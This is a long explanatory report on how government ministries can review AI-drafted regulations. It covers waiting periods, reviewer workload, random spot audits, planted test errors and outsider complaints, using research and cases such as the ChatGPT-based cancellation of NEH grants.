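| The AI's answer and 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| The AI's answer and 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The AI's answer, 25 seconds and a note that its confidence was low | 43.8% |
| 25 seconds and no AI answer | 61.8% |

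The extra seven and a half seconds had almost no effect on their own, and even with the note, people did far worse than those who never saw the AI's answer. This is another reason for reviewers to write down their own views before opening a draft.

What people do during a delay probably matters more than its length. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) found that people doing simple visual tasks followed an algorithm's good advice more, and its bad advice somewhat less, when it responded more slowly. Interviews suggested that they often used the wait to think about the task. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a forced ten-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance among people who trusted the AI highly. Showing people with little trust an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice didn't improve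 their decisions. The study tested these delays on only one task.

A delay can also make the AI look better than it is. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used the same model with waits of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds rated its output as less thoughtful and less useful, although people used the system in much the same way whatever the wait. But *Slow response times undermine trust* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that slower responses reduced trust in algorithms that make predictions, perhaps because people think predicting is easy for a machine. So a slower AI tool won't necessarily make a ministry's staff more sceptical.

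These delays lasted seconds, so they are weak evidence about a three-day wait before a vote. The Congressional Research Service describes the House's rule in detail but doesn't report whether it has reduced mistakes in bills. The claim that legislative waiting periods prevent drafting errors is therefore an inference from other kinds of work. Researchers could count how many California bills passed before and after Proposition 54 later needed corrections. They could also compare House bills that waited 72 hours with bills that didn't, though rushed bills may have more errors for other reasons.

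### Ten texts in the same three days

A 72-hour waiting period is ample time to read the invented regulation once, which takes 6.3 hours. But if ten texts of that length arrive together, their waiting periods can all run at once, while one person has to read the texts one after another. That takes 63 hours, leaving nine for sleep and everything else.

A full-time reviewer has perhaps 24 working hours in those three days. If she divides them equally and reads each text before looking anything up, at three minutes a statement, she can do this much:

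| Texts in 72 hours | Hours for each | Share of each text she can read | Statements she can then look up in each (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | All | 354 |
| 2 | 12 | All | 114 |
| 3 | 8 | All | 34 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 76% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 38% | 0 |

Every text in the table has waited the full 72 hours. When drafting a regulation took months, few ministries could produce ten at once, so a fixed delay also gave reviewers reasonable time. AI drafting removes that limit, so the same delay protects each text less as the number of texts grows. The ministry can hire more reviewers, but the minister who signs the texts still has less time for each one.

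### Costs of a delay, and who benefits from it

In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than a drafting error. If contaminated water reaches a town, the minister may have to act that afternoon. She could approve a short text that expires after 30 days, which would give her staff time to review a permanent one.

A publication rule can also discourage corrections. If a reviewer finds a wrong fee on the third day and fixing it restarts the 72 hours, officials may be tempted to leave the error in. The ministry could allow a shorter second wait, perhaps 24 hours, for changes that only correct a listed error. Someone should compare the two versions to make sure nothing else changed.

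Lobbyists can use the delay too. A large water company can pay a lawyer to read the regulation on the first day and ask for an exemption on the second, while a small rural supplier may not know that the text exists. The company may have found a real mistake, so the ministry shouldn't ignore its request. The ministry can publish each request for a change with the name of whoever made it.

Often nobody uses the time. Weekends count towards the House's 72 hours, so if a bill appears on Friday evening, members can take it up on Monday evening. Even in the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, where people couldn't move on until their 10 to 25 seconds were up, only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of that time. A minister who wants her reviewer to spend 20 hours on a regulation needs to clear those hours in the reviewer's diary and give some of the reviewer's other work to someone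 else.

A delay can still work if neither the minister nor her staff use it, provided the text is public and outsiders read it. The objection that undid Kingsland's data center ordinance came from outside city hall, but only after the vote. A publication period gives outsiders a chance to object while the text can still change. They can also handle many drafts on different subjects better than a minister can, because water suppliers will read the one about pipes and landlords the one about housing. But if ten drafts were about water, the same few suppliers would have to read them all and, like the minister, would soon have too much to read.

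### Limiting the volume

Limiting how many texts a reviewer receives keeps the time for each from shrinking. Suppose the ministry wants its reviewer to read every regulation once and look up 100 statements in it. That takes 11.3 hours for each regulation, so she can handle two in three days, or 24 working hours. The ministry would then send her no more than two in that time, and the other eight would wait.

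Drafters would have to decide which two regulations matter most, which a 72-hour delay doesn't require. When drafting took months, they had a reason to drop a regulation that wasn't worth the effort, but they have little reason to do so if a draft takes an hour or two.

The ministry should count words rather than documents, or drafters will combine ten regulations into one. It should also watch for officials who avoid the limit by issuing rules as informal guidance. Whoever decides the order of the queue gains power over policy, because they can keep a regulation from reaching the minister by always placing others ahead of it.

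The Patent Office already works partly this way, because it sets hours for each application and lets the surplus wait in a backlog. In a 2023 Hamilton Project proposal, Frakes and Wasserman suggest giving examiners more time and limiting repeat applications, which would shorten the queue. Their proposal isn't evidence of how well such limits work, and the office has less control over how many applications the public files than a minister has over how much her own drafters produce.

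A minister who doesn't want a formal limit can run the waiting periods one at a time, starting the 72 hours for each regulation only when the previous period ends. Ten regulations would then take 30 days, and the reviewer would have 24 working hours for any regulation whose period ran from Monday to Wednesday. If the ministry counted only working days, the reviewer would have 24 working hours for every regulation.

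## Auditing random samples and planting known errors

With 24 working hours, the reviewer of the hypothetical 200-page regulation can read it once and look up 354 of its 1,000 checkable statements. If she picks the ones that seem odd, she may well find more errors than by picking at random, but nobody can estimate how many errors remain among the 646 she skipped. Picking at random makes that estimate possible. A spot audit is a thorough check of a randomly chosen part of the work. The ministry can audit a raw draft to decide whether it is worth reviewing, or a reviewed draft to estimate how much the reviewer missed.

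### Drawing the sample

A spot audit of a long text could run like this:

1. The ministry chooses the unit it will count. For a regulation, this is usually a checkable statement. For a court brief it might be a citation, and for a stack of letters a whole letter.
2. Once the text is final, someone numbers every unit. An AI tool can prepare the list, but a person should compare a few pages with it, because nobody can draw a statement that isn't on the list.
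3. Before the draw, the minister's office writes down how many units the auditor will check and how many errors will send the text back. It also says what counts as an error. A statement whose source nobody can find should count.
4. Someone outside the drafting team has a computer pick the numbers at random.
5. The auditor opens the source for each unit, compares it with the text and notes the page.
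6. If the errors reach the limit, the drafters recheck the whole text, not just the sample. The corrected version then gets a fresh draw.

The error rate depends on whether the audit counts statements or letters. If 2% of statements are wrong and each letter contains ten statements, about 18% of the letters contain an error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A drafter could truthfully report either figure, so the ministry should choose the unit first.

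Drawing whole pages is easier than numbering 1,000 statements, but it is less likely to catch an error if errors cluster. Suppose all 20 errors in the regulation are on ten of its 200 pages. A random draw of 28 pages, with about 140 statements, has a 79% chance of including at least one of those ten pages. If the auditor draws 139 statements individually, he has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

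### What 139 statements can show

To see where the 95% comes from, imagine scattering the 20 errors over the 1,000 statements one at a time. The sample misses them all only if each error lands among the 861 statements that the auditor doesn't check. The chance of that is:

(861/1,000) × (860/999) × … × (842/981) ≈ 0.05

So he has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, if looking up a wrong statement always reveals the mistake. The lookups take about seven hours at three minutes each.

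But if a single error would be fatal, such as a penalty with no basis in law, he has only a 13.9% chance of drawing it. To have a 95% chance, he would have to check 950 statements. A random audit is therefore useful for judging a draft's overall quality, but it will probably miss a single fatal error unless it covers most of the draft.

Even his estimate of quality is rough. If he finds three errors in the sample, his best estimate is about 22 in the whole text, but the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 60. If he finds none, the regulation could still contain nearly 20.

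The limit that sends a text back also involves a trade-off:

| Wrong statements in the text (of 1,000) | Sent back if he finds 1 or more | Sent back if he finds 2 or more | Sent back if he finds 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 53% | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | 95% | 79% | 54% |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |

A limit of one error catches most bad drafts but also sends back half of the drafts with only five errors. A limit of two seems a reasonable compromise for a text this long. Whatever the limit, nobody should be able to draw a new sample because they dislike the result. With a limit of two, a draft with 20 errors passes a single audit 21% of the time. If officials may draw up to three samples, the same unchanged draft passes at least once about half the time.

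### Sampling by consequence

The auditor can improve his odds of finding the fatal error without doing more work. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 statements set penalties, create powers or could force a small supplier to close. He checks all 60, then draws 79 at random from the other 940.

If the fatal error is among the 60, he will now find it. If it is somewhere else, his chance of finding it falls from 13.9% to 8.4%. Even if the ministry's 60 have only a 50% chance of including it, his overall chance rises to 54%. Sixty statements picked at random would include it 6% of the time, so the method is worthwhile as long as the ministry's choice does better than that.

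He has to keep the two groups separate when he estimates the total. Suppose he finds four errors among the 60 and one among the 79. If he treated all 139 as one random sample, he would estimate 36 errors in the regulation. The right estimate is about 16, the four he found plus roughly 12 among the other 940.

Factory inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat found more extreme polluters when they used their own judgement to choose which plants to visit than when visits were assigned at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that doubled the inspection rate for some plants by adding random visits. The sample included 960 plants, 481 of which faced the extra inspections, according to J-PAL's page on the study. Compliance rose only slightly.

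When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, these inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though that figure depends on the researchers' model of how plants and inspectors behave. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its choices could have been even better.

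A ministry likewise has reason both to use its judgement and to doubt it. The random part of the audit can show when that judgement is wrong. If serious errors keep turning up among the 79, the ministry is choosing the wrong 60.

### Sampling within a single document

Statistics can apply to a single piece of writing, although Williams thinks otherwise. The statements in a finished regulation are a fixed set that an auditor can count. He draws 139 of them to learn about the other 861, just as a lawyer samples documents from a warehouse to learn about the rest. The randomness comes from the auditor's draw, so it doesn't matter that an AI system wrote the text only once.

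Williams is right that the result doesn't apply to the next regulation, which may cover a harder subject or come from a changed model. A department could pool samples from many similar drafts to estimate how often its AI tool makes errors, but it would have to start again whenever the tool changed. Sampling also can't reveal omissions, since a missing appeal procedure isn't on the numbered list from which the sample is drawn. And some legal errors, such as overstating an argument's authority, are matters of opinion, so two auditors might count them differently.

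One option he lists for a lawyer who doesn't have the resources to verify everything is to check what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the filing. If she checked a random sample, she could at least estimate that risk.

### What audits changed in Indonesia and Brazil

Audits may also improve work before they happen, because people know their work might be checked. The best evidence is about theft. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

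To measure the missing money, Olken's engineers dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. His team surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during construction.

In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing. The audits cut this by about eight percentage points, although estimates ranged from five to nine depending on the method and the items included. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

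Almost 20% of the money still went missing in villages where officials knew an audit was coming. Auditors reported problems in 90% of these villages, but mostly procedural ones, such as missing receipts, which prove little about theft. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that auditors check only citations may neglect the fees.

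Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100%, whereas Brazil's federal government began in 2003 to draw municipalities at random and send auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities.

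Avis and colleagues found no clear reduction in mismanagement, which included badly completed documents and poorly stored food. They estimated a fall of about 2%, with a plausible range from a 10% fall to a 6% rise. Audits might therefore reduce mismanagement as much as corruption, but the study isn't good evidence that they do. They also cite an experiment in which the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

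### Deterring the reviewer

An AI system has no job or election to lose, so the threat of an audit can't deter it from careless drafting. A ministry could tell the system that an auditor will check the text, but the ministry would have to test whether that instruction reduced errors. A contract could tie the supplier's payment to the error rate in random samples. Without such a contract, an audit can deter only the reviewer, who may be tempted to sign without looking anything up.

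A reviewer who signs for a check she never made is acting deliberately, like someone who bills for gravel that was never delivered. Missing a wrong fee after an honest search is closer to the mismanagement in Brazil. Audits will therefore probably reduce skipped checks more than missed errors, though none of these experiments involved people who review texts.

A failed audit doesn't show whether the reviewer missed some errors or skipped the review. If she finds 12 of the 20 errors, as in the earlier examples, eight remain, and with a limit of two errors her text fails the audit 31% of the time. If she skips the review, all 20 remain and the text fails 79% of the time. So one failure is weak evidence against her, and punishing her for it would be unfair. The auditor should open the pages she recorded and check whether they support what she wrote.

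### Auditing the auditors

Auditors can skip checks too, especially if the people they audit hire them. In Gujarat, polluting factories usually chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

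The researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a randomly chosen 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from picking better auditors. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't isolate the effect of each. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeating the readings does less good if factories can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring him again.

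A ministry can copy most of this. The drafting division shouldn't choose the auditor or write his appraisal, and the auditor needs enough paid hours to do the lookups. A second person can repeat 28 of the auditor's 139 lookups in about an hour and a half.

However, repeating lookups is a weaker test for a text than for a factory. Pollution varies, so an auditor who invents a reading will often be caught. But if 2% of a text's statements are wrong, an auditor who marks every statement "correct" without opening a source will be right 98% of the time. There is a 56% chance that the 28 repeated lookups will include no wrong statements, in which case the auditor's record will look perfect.

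Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need it, because pollution changes by itself. A ministry could use Rahman's method by putting five false statements on the auditor's list. An auditor who ticked everything would miss all five. The false statements appear only on the list, so nobody has to remove them from the regulation.

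### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors can test working reviewers as well as auditors. Researchers use them to test AI critics and journal reviewers, and airports use them to test security staff on the job. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat and, in either case, shows a message saying it was artificial. It also gives screeners more practice with objects they would otherwise rarely see.

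Software engineers call the method error seeding and use it to estimate how many faults remain in a program:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

Suppose the regulation contains 20 real errors and the ministry plants 20 more. The reviewer finds 15 of the planted errors and 12 of the real ones. The formula gives a total of 16 real errors (12 × 20/15), which implies that four remain. Eight actually remain, and the estimate is too low because the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones.

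To make the test fairer, the ministry can reuse mistakes that auditors found in earlier AI drafts, especially those that reviewers missed. It can also delete a necessary provision from a draft, which is one of the few ways to measure how well a reviewer notices omissions. As with any check, it should also count how many correct statements the reviewer queries.

A single test gives only a rough estimate of how well a reviewer catches errors. If she finds 15 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Several small tests over a year would give a better estimate, and planting five errors at a time would distort her normal work less than planting 20 at once.

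Axon's AI tool Draft One drafts police reports from body-camera audio, and the company has offered a setting that inserts obvious errors for the officer to delete. Deleting an absurd sentence shows that the officer read that sentence, but she might still miss a wrong street name, which could matter in court.

### Removing the errors and keeping reviewers' trust

A false penalty planted in a draft regulation can end up in the law, whereas a fake gun added to an X-ray image disappears with the image. If the ministry plants 20 errors in the only copy of a regulation and someone later removes each one with 99% reliability, there is still an 18% chance that at least one survives.

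The ministry should therefore plant errors only in a separate copy. One official keeps the clean text and a list of every planted error. When the reviewer finishes, this official tells her which errors were planted and transfers her valid corrections to the clean text by hand. Comparison software then confirms that those corrections are the only changes to the clean text. The minister signs the clean text, and the test copy never leaves the review team.

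The official should reveal the planted errors on the day the review ends. A reviewer who believes a false penalty is real may phone a water supplier about it, and the rumour could keep spreading after the correction. If the reviewer needs to consult outsiders during the review, the ministry should test her on an old regulation instead, though she may recognise it.

Secret tests can also make staff feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The ministry should tell reviewers that it sometimes plants errors, without saying when or how many. A reviewer who knew there were five might stop looking after the fifth. Warning reviewers needn't spoil the test. In the 1998 medical journal trial, reviewers who knew they were in a study performed much like those who didn't.

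Reviewers may also mistake real errors for planted ones. A reviewer who finds an impossible date may assume that somebody already knows about it and not report it. Reviewers therefore have to report every error they find, and the official with the list of planted errors sorts out which ones were real.

How managers use the scores probably matters most. If a reviewer loses her bonus over a low score, colleagues will warn one another about test copies. A ministry could instead use the first year's results to learn which kinds of error its reviewers miss, and assign someone who knows the relevant subject to look for them.

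## Relying on outsiders to raise the alarm

Audits and planted errors reveal only the mistakes that a ministry pays someone to look for. Water suppliers, householders and journalists will read parts of the invented water pipe regulation without being paid, because it affects them or might make a story. A minister could therefore spend less on checking and wait for complaints. Political scientists have long debated whether legislators who rely on complaints are neglecting their job.

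### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named the two approaches. In police-patrol oversight, legislators check a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they make rules that let affected people complain, and they act when somebody does. Other scholars had accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress preferred fire alarms, for good reasons.

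A patrol takes legislators' own time, whereas with an alarm, complainants do most of the looking for violations. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a student summary of the article, adds that laws often state their goals vaguely, so legislators may not recognise a violation until someone complains. If the water pipe regulation told suppliers to inspect "at reasonable intervals", an auditor could hardly mark the phrase wrong, but a supplier ordered to inspect every month would soon explain the problem with it.

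Alarms also suit legislators who want to be re-elected, because alarms draw attention to whatever voters and interest groups care about most. A politician might therefore prefer them even if they don't catch most errors. A minister who thinks only about re-election can ignore an error that nobody complains about.

### When to believe a complaint

People who complain may exaggerate or lie. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, used a mathematical model to work out when a legislator can learn from them. She has to choose between an agency's proposal and the existing policy. An outsider who knows more than she does tells her that the proposal is better or worse for her. She can learn something from this only if at least one of these conditions holds:

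- The outsider pays a penalty if caught lying.
- Someone who knows the facts has done something costly that she can observe.
- The outsider probably wants the same outcome as she does.
- Someone else may check the claim.

In the model, the expected penalty for lying is t × v, where t is the penalty and v is the chance that someone exposes the lie. Suppose a water company exaggerates its costs to win an exemption worth £100,000. The penalty is £300,000 and the chance of exposure is 20%, so the expected penalty is £60,000. The company keeps the exemption only if nobody exposes the lie, so its expected gain is £80,000 and lying pays. If a rival supplier checks the claim and raises the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected penalty rises to £150,000 and the expected gain falls to £50,000, so lying no longer pays.

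But if the exemption is worth £1 million, lying is worthwhile even with the rival watching. Penalties deter lies told for a small gain more easily than lies told for a large one, so the minister should check most carefully when the complainant has most to gain. Lupia and McCubbins recommend encouraging competition between opponents who would each like to damage the other's reputation for honesty.

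In the paper's example, a legislator who knows that a proposal took an agency a lot of work to prepare can infer that the agency wants more than a trivial change. AI drafting weakens that inference, because long proposals now take little effort. It also makes complaints easier to write, so a long letter is no longer much evidence that the sender cares.

### Whether alarms lead to corrections

Later research suggests that Congress patrols more than its critics thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite Balla and Deering (2013), among others, as evidence that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. It opens with a 2019 ProPublica story about a secret Facebook group for Border Patrol agents. A committee that reads such a story and then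 searches an agency's files is responding to an alarm by starting a patrol, so it is hard to separate the two by counting hearings.

It is also unclear how much agencies improve once legislators act. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) studied payments that US agencies should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, which came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. An agency's error rate fell in the years after a committee questioned it about these payments, but the effect was roughly a tenth of the 1% yearly reduction that the government's budget office has called a success. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average error rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021.

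Committees did not choose agencies for hearings at random, though Ban and Hill found no sign that earlier changes in an agency's error rate predicted a hearing. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* reports a more favourable result, that an agency's infraction was 18.5% less likely to recur if a committee held a hearing about it. Both findings could be right. Officials can learn exactly what to stop from a hearing about one infraction, whereas wrong payments have many causes, including fraud and poor records. Likewise, a minister can expect a complaint about one fee to get that fee corrected, but it probably won't make the next draft more accurate.

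Congress knows the error rate for payments only because agencies audit samples of them. Counting complaints would not have produced it.

### What an outsider needs

For an outsider to stop an error in an AI-drafted text from doing harm:

1. Someone whom the error harms, or who is interested enough to look, must be able to notice it.
2. That person must be able to get the text and its sources.
3. She needs somewhere to report the error.
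4. Someone must respond before the harm is done.

The lawyers who found the problem in *Arbuckle v Tanner* had the first three: a strong reason to look, another version to compare with, and a court that would listen. According to Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, the other side had filed AI-generated court transcripts bearing the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. The lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody found the problem by rereading the filed transcripts more closely.

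Outsiders could check the sources in South Africa's draft AI policy because its bibliography was public, even though there were no opposing lawyers to scrutinize it. Article One, a civil rights group, identified invented sources, and the newspaper News24 reported that several of the journals did not exist. According to iAfrica, the government withdrew the draft in late April, the same month it was published, and was the first to formally withdraw an official document over material invented by AI.

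Academics raised similar complaints about a report Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. Deloitte corrected it and refunded part of its fee. The Trump administration replaced its faulty report on children's health within hours of promising a corrected version, so it can't have had much time to check whether the conclusions still held.

Outsiders found invented sources in all three documents. Those are among the easiest errors to find because anyone can search for a journal, while a reader needs the right fee schedule to notice a wrong fee. National policies also attract more readers than a small city's ordinances. In Kingsland, the faults in the ordinances were found only after the votes.

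Outsiders may also depend on legislators to get the information they need. Cook and Fortunato argue that American police forces often fail to report important data, including killings by officers, partly because the legislatures that oversee them lack the resources to make them report it. So relying on outsiders still requires someone with the power to make an agency publish its sources.

### The cancelled grants

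Outsiders can feel the harm of a decision at once without being able to see how it was made, as a 2026 American ruling shows. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) says the endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, relied on information from subordinates.

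According to Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, officials pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). They asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation. ChatGPT labelled a study of whaling as DEI. The officials hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT or examined any of the applications, and the court found no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed its explanations.

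A grantee would have spotted that mistake immediately, because she knew her own project. But she received only a termination notice. The government did not at first hand over its ChatGPT records in the lawsuit. When it did, the records confirmed that the court had been given false information.

Grantees sued in May 2025, according to CBS News. A year later, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution. She also found that staff of DOGE, the new government efficiency department, had exercised decisive authority over them without any legal right. She rejected the government's argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The case shows how slowly an alarm can work, but it is weaker evidence of a new legal duty, because she didn't rule that officials must always check AI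 output.

Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that the court also forbade the government to spend the money on anything else. But by the time the court ruled, on 7 May 2026, the grant periods of four of the five plaintiffs whose dates the ruling lists had ended. Elizabeth Kadetsky's had ended a week earlier. Her $60,000 grant had required her to take a year's leave from her job, and the court could not give her that year back. Another plaintiff, Lee Jasperse, had lost a fellowship that depended on the funding.

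### A channel with no reports

A reporting system can also receive no reports of a problem because nobody designed it for that problem. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives hospital staff two general-purpose chat tools, which some use to draft medical notes. Staff can report errors and near misses to a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes a search of that system that found no mention of AI.

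That is poor evidence that the tools caused no errors. The system had no category for AI, and staff had no way to identify which records an AI had helped to write. Someone reporting a wrong dose might classify it by what happened to the patient and never mention the chatbot. The inspector general cites a study of AI-drafted clinical notes that found a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5%. Of those errors, 44% were rated serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. VA staff may have corrected many such errors, but no one can tell from the reports.

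In this case a patrol, the inspector general's review, discovered that the alarm didn't work. The VA's patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but got no formal decision. The centre now plans to add one, and the VA aims to finish building AI into its safety monitoring by April 2027.

A ministry can test its own channel by asking someone outside the drafting team to report a known error through the public form, then timing how long the correction takes. The form should ask for the page, the mistake and a source. It should not ask whether AI was involved, because an outsider such as a water supplier has no way of knowing. An official with the saved drafts can add this information later.

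Whoever receives the reports also needs the power to suspend a provision while someone checks it, and must make sure the corrected text replaces the wrong one. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had removed invented authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected draft was filed.

### What alarms miss

Whether people complain depends on how harm is distributed as well as how large it is. Suppose a mistake in the water pipe regulation overcharges 40,000 households by £2 a year. The total is £80,000, but few people will spend an hour complaining about £2. If the same mistake cost one company £80,000, its lawyer would probably complain within the week.

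Organised groups also have no reason to report errors in their favour. If a draft sets the inspection fee too low, the suppliers are least likely to object, even though they are most likely to notice. Hall and Miler (2008) describe how interest groups raise alarms and then help sympathetic legislators follow them up, which makes it harder for groups without staff to compete. The minister may hear a lot about the large companies' problems and conclude that the rural suppliers have none.

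Omissions can stay hidden for longer. If the regulation lacks an appeal procedure, nobody may notice until a supplier wants to challenge a penalty, and by then the supplier may have already paid it. A supplier who never learns that there should have been an appeal procedure can't report that it is missing.

AI tools can also bury valid complaints. Suppose a ministry used to receive 40 complaints about a regulation, ten of them valid, and an official needed 15 minutes for each. He could read them all in ten hours. Now chatbots help people send 1,000, of which 12 are valid. He can still read only 40 in ten hours, and if he picks them at random, he will probably find none of the valid ones.

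Charging for complaints would reduce their number, but it would deter small rural suppliers before large companies. A better first step is to group letters that make the same point, so the official checks each point once. If the 1,000 letters make 60 distinct points, he needs 15 hours instead of 250. He should also read a sample from each group, since software might put a supplier's account of an impossible inspection in with hundreds of general complaints about cost.

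### Which documents to check before signing

Patrols and alarms have different costs and tend to find different errors:

| | Patrol | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The ministry pays for every hour of checking | Outsiders do most of the searching, but the ministry must sort their complaints |
| Delay | The check can finish before signature | Complaints often arrive after publication, and sometimes after the harm |
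| Errors it finds best | Wrong fees, dates and citations, whoever they affect | Rules that don't work in practice, and errors that cost someone a lot |
| Errors it often misses | Vague or unworkable rules that match their sources | Small losses for many people, omissions, and errors that favour organised groups |

The choice between them depends mostly on whether the harm can be reversed. A check before signature is worth its cost if:

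p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the text contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss that would remain after someone complained and the ministry corrected the text, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose p is 10%, d is 60% and C is £400. If the error is a wrong fee that the ministry can refund, L might be £2,000 in administrative costs. The check then saves £120 on average, which is less than it costs. If the error could force a small supplier to close, with a loss of £100,000 that no correction would undo, the check saves £6,000 on average.

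Few ministries will know these figures, so a simpler rule may be more useful. A ministry can rely mainly on complaints if the people affected are likely to notice an error and report it quickly, and if correcting it later would put them back where they were. It should check every other text before the minister signs.

Under this rule, the ministry could rely mostly on complaints to find errors in a schedule of refundable supplier fees. It should still audit a random sample of the fees, because suppliers won't report the ones that are too low. The ministry could also refund a £2 household charge, but it should check the charge before signing because few households would complain. It should also check a decision to cancel grants before signing, because the grantees will complain at once but may wait a year for an answer.

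The ministry may discover that it put a document in the wrong group. For each error an outsider reports, it should record who found it, how many days after signature they found it, and whether the harm could still be undone. If complaints about a type of document regularly arrive too late to undo the harm, the ministry should start checking that type before signature.
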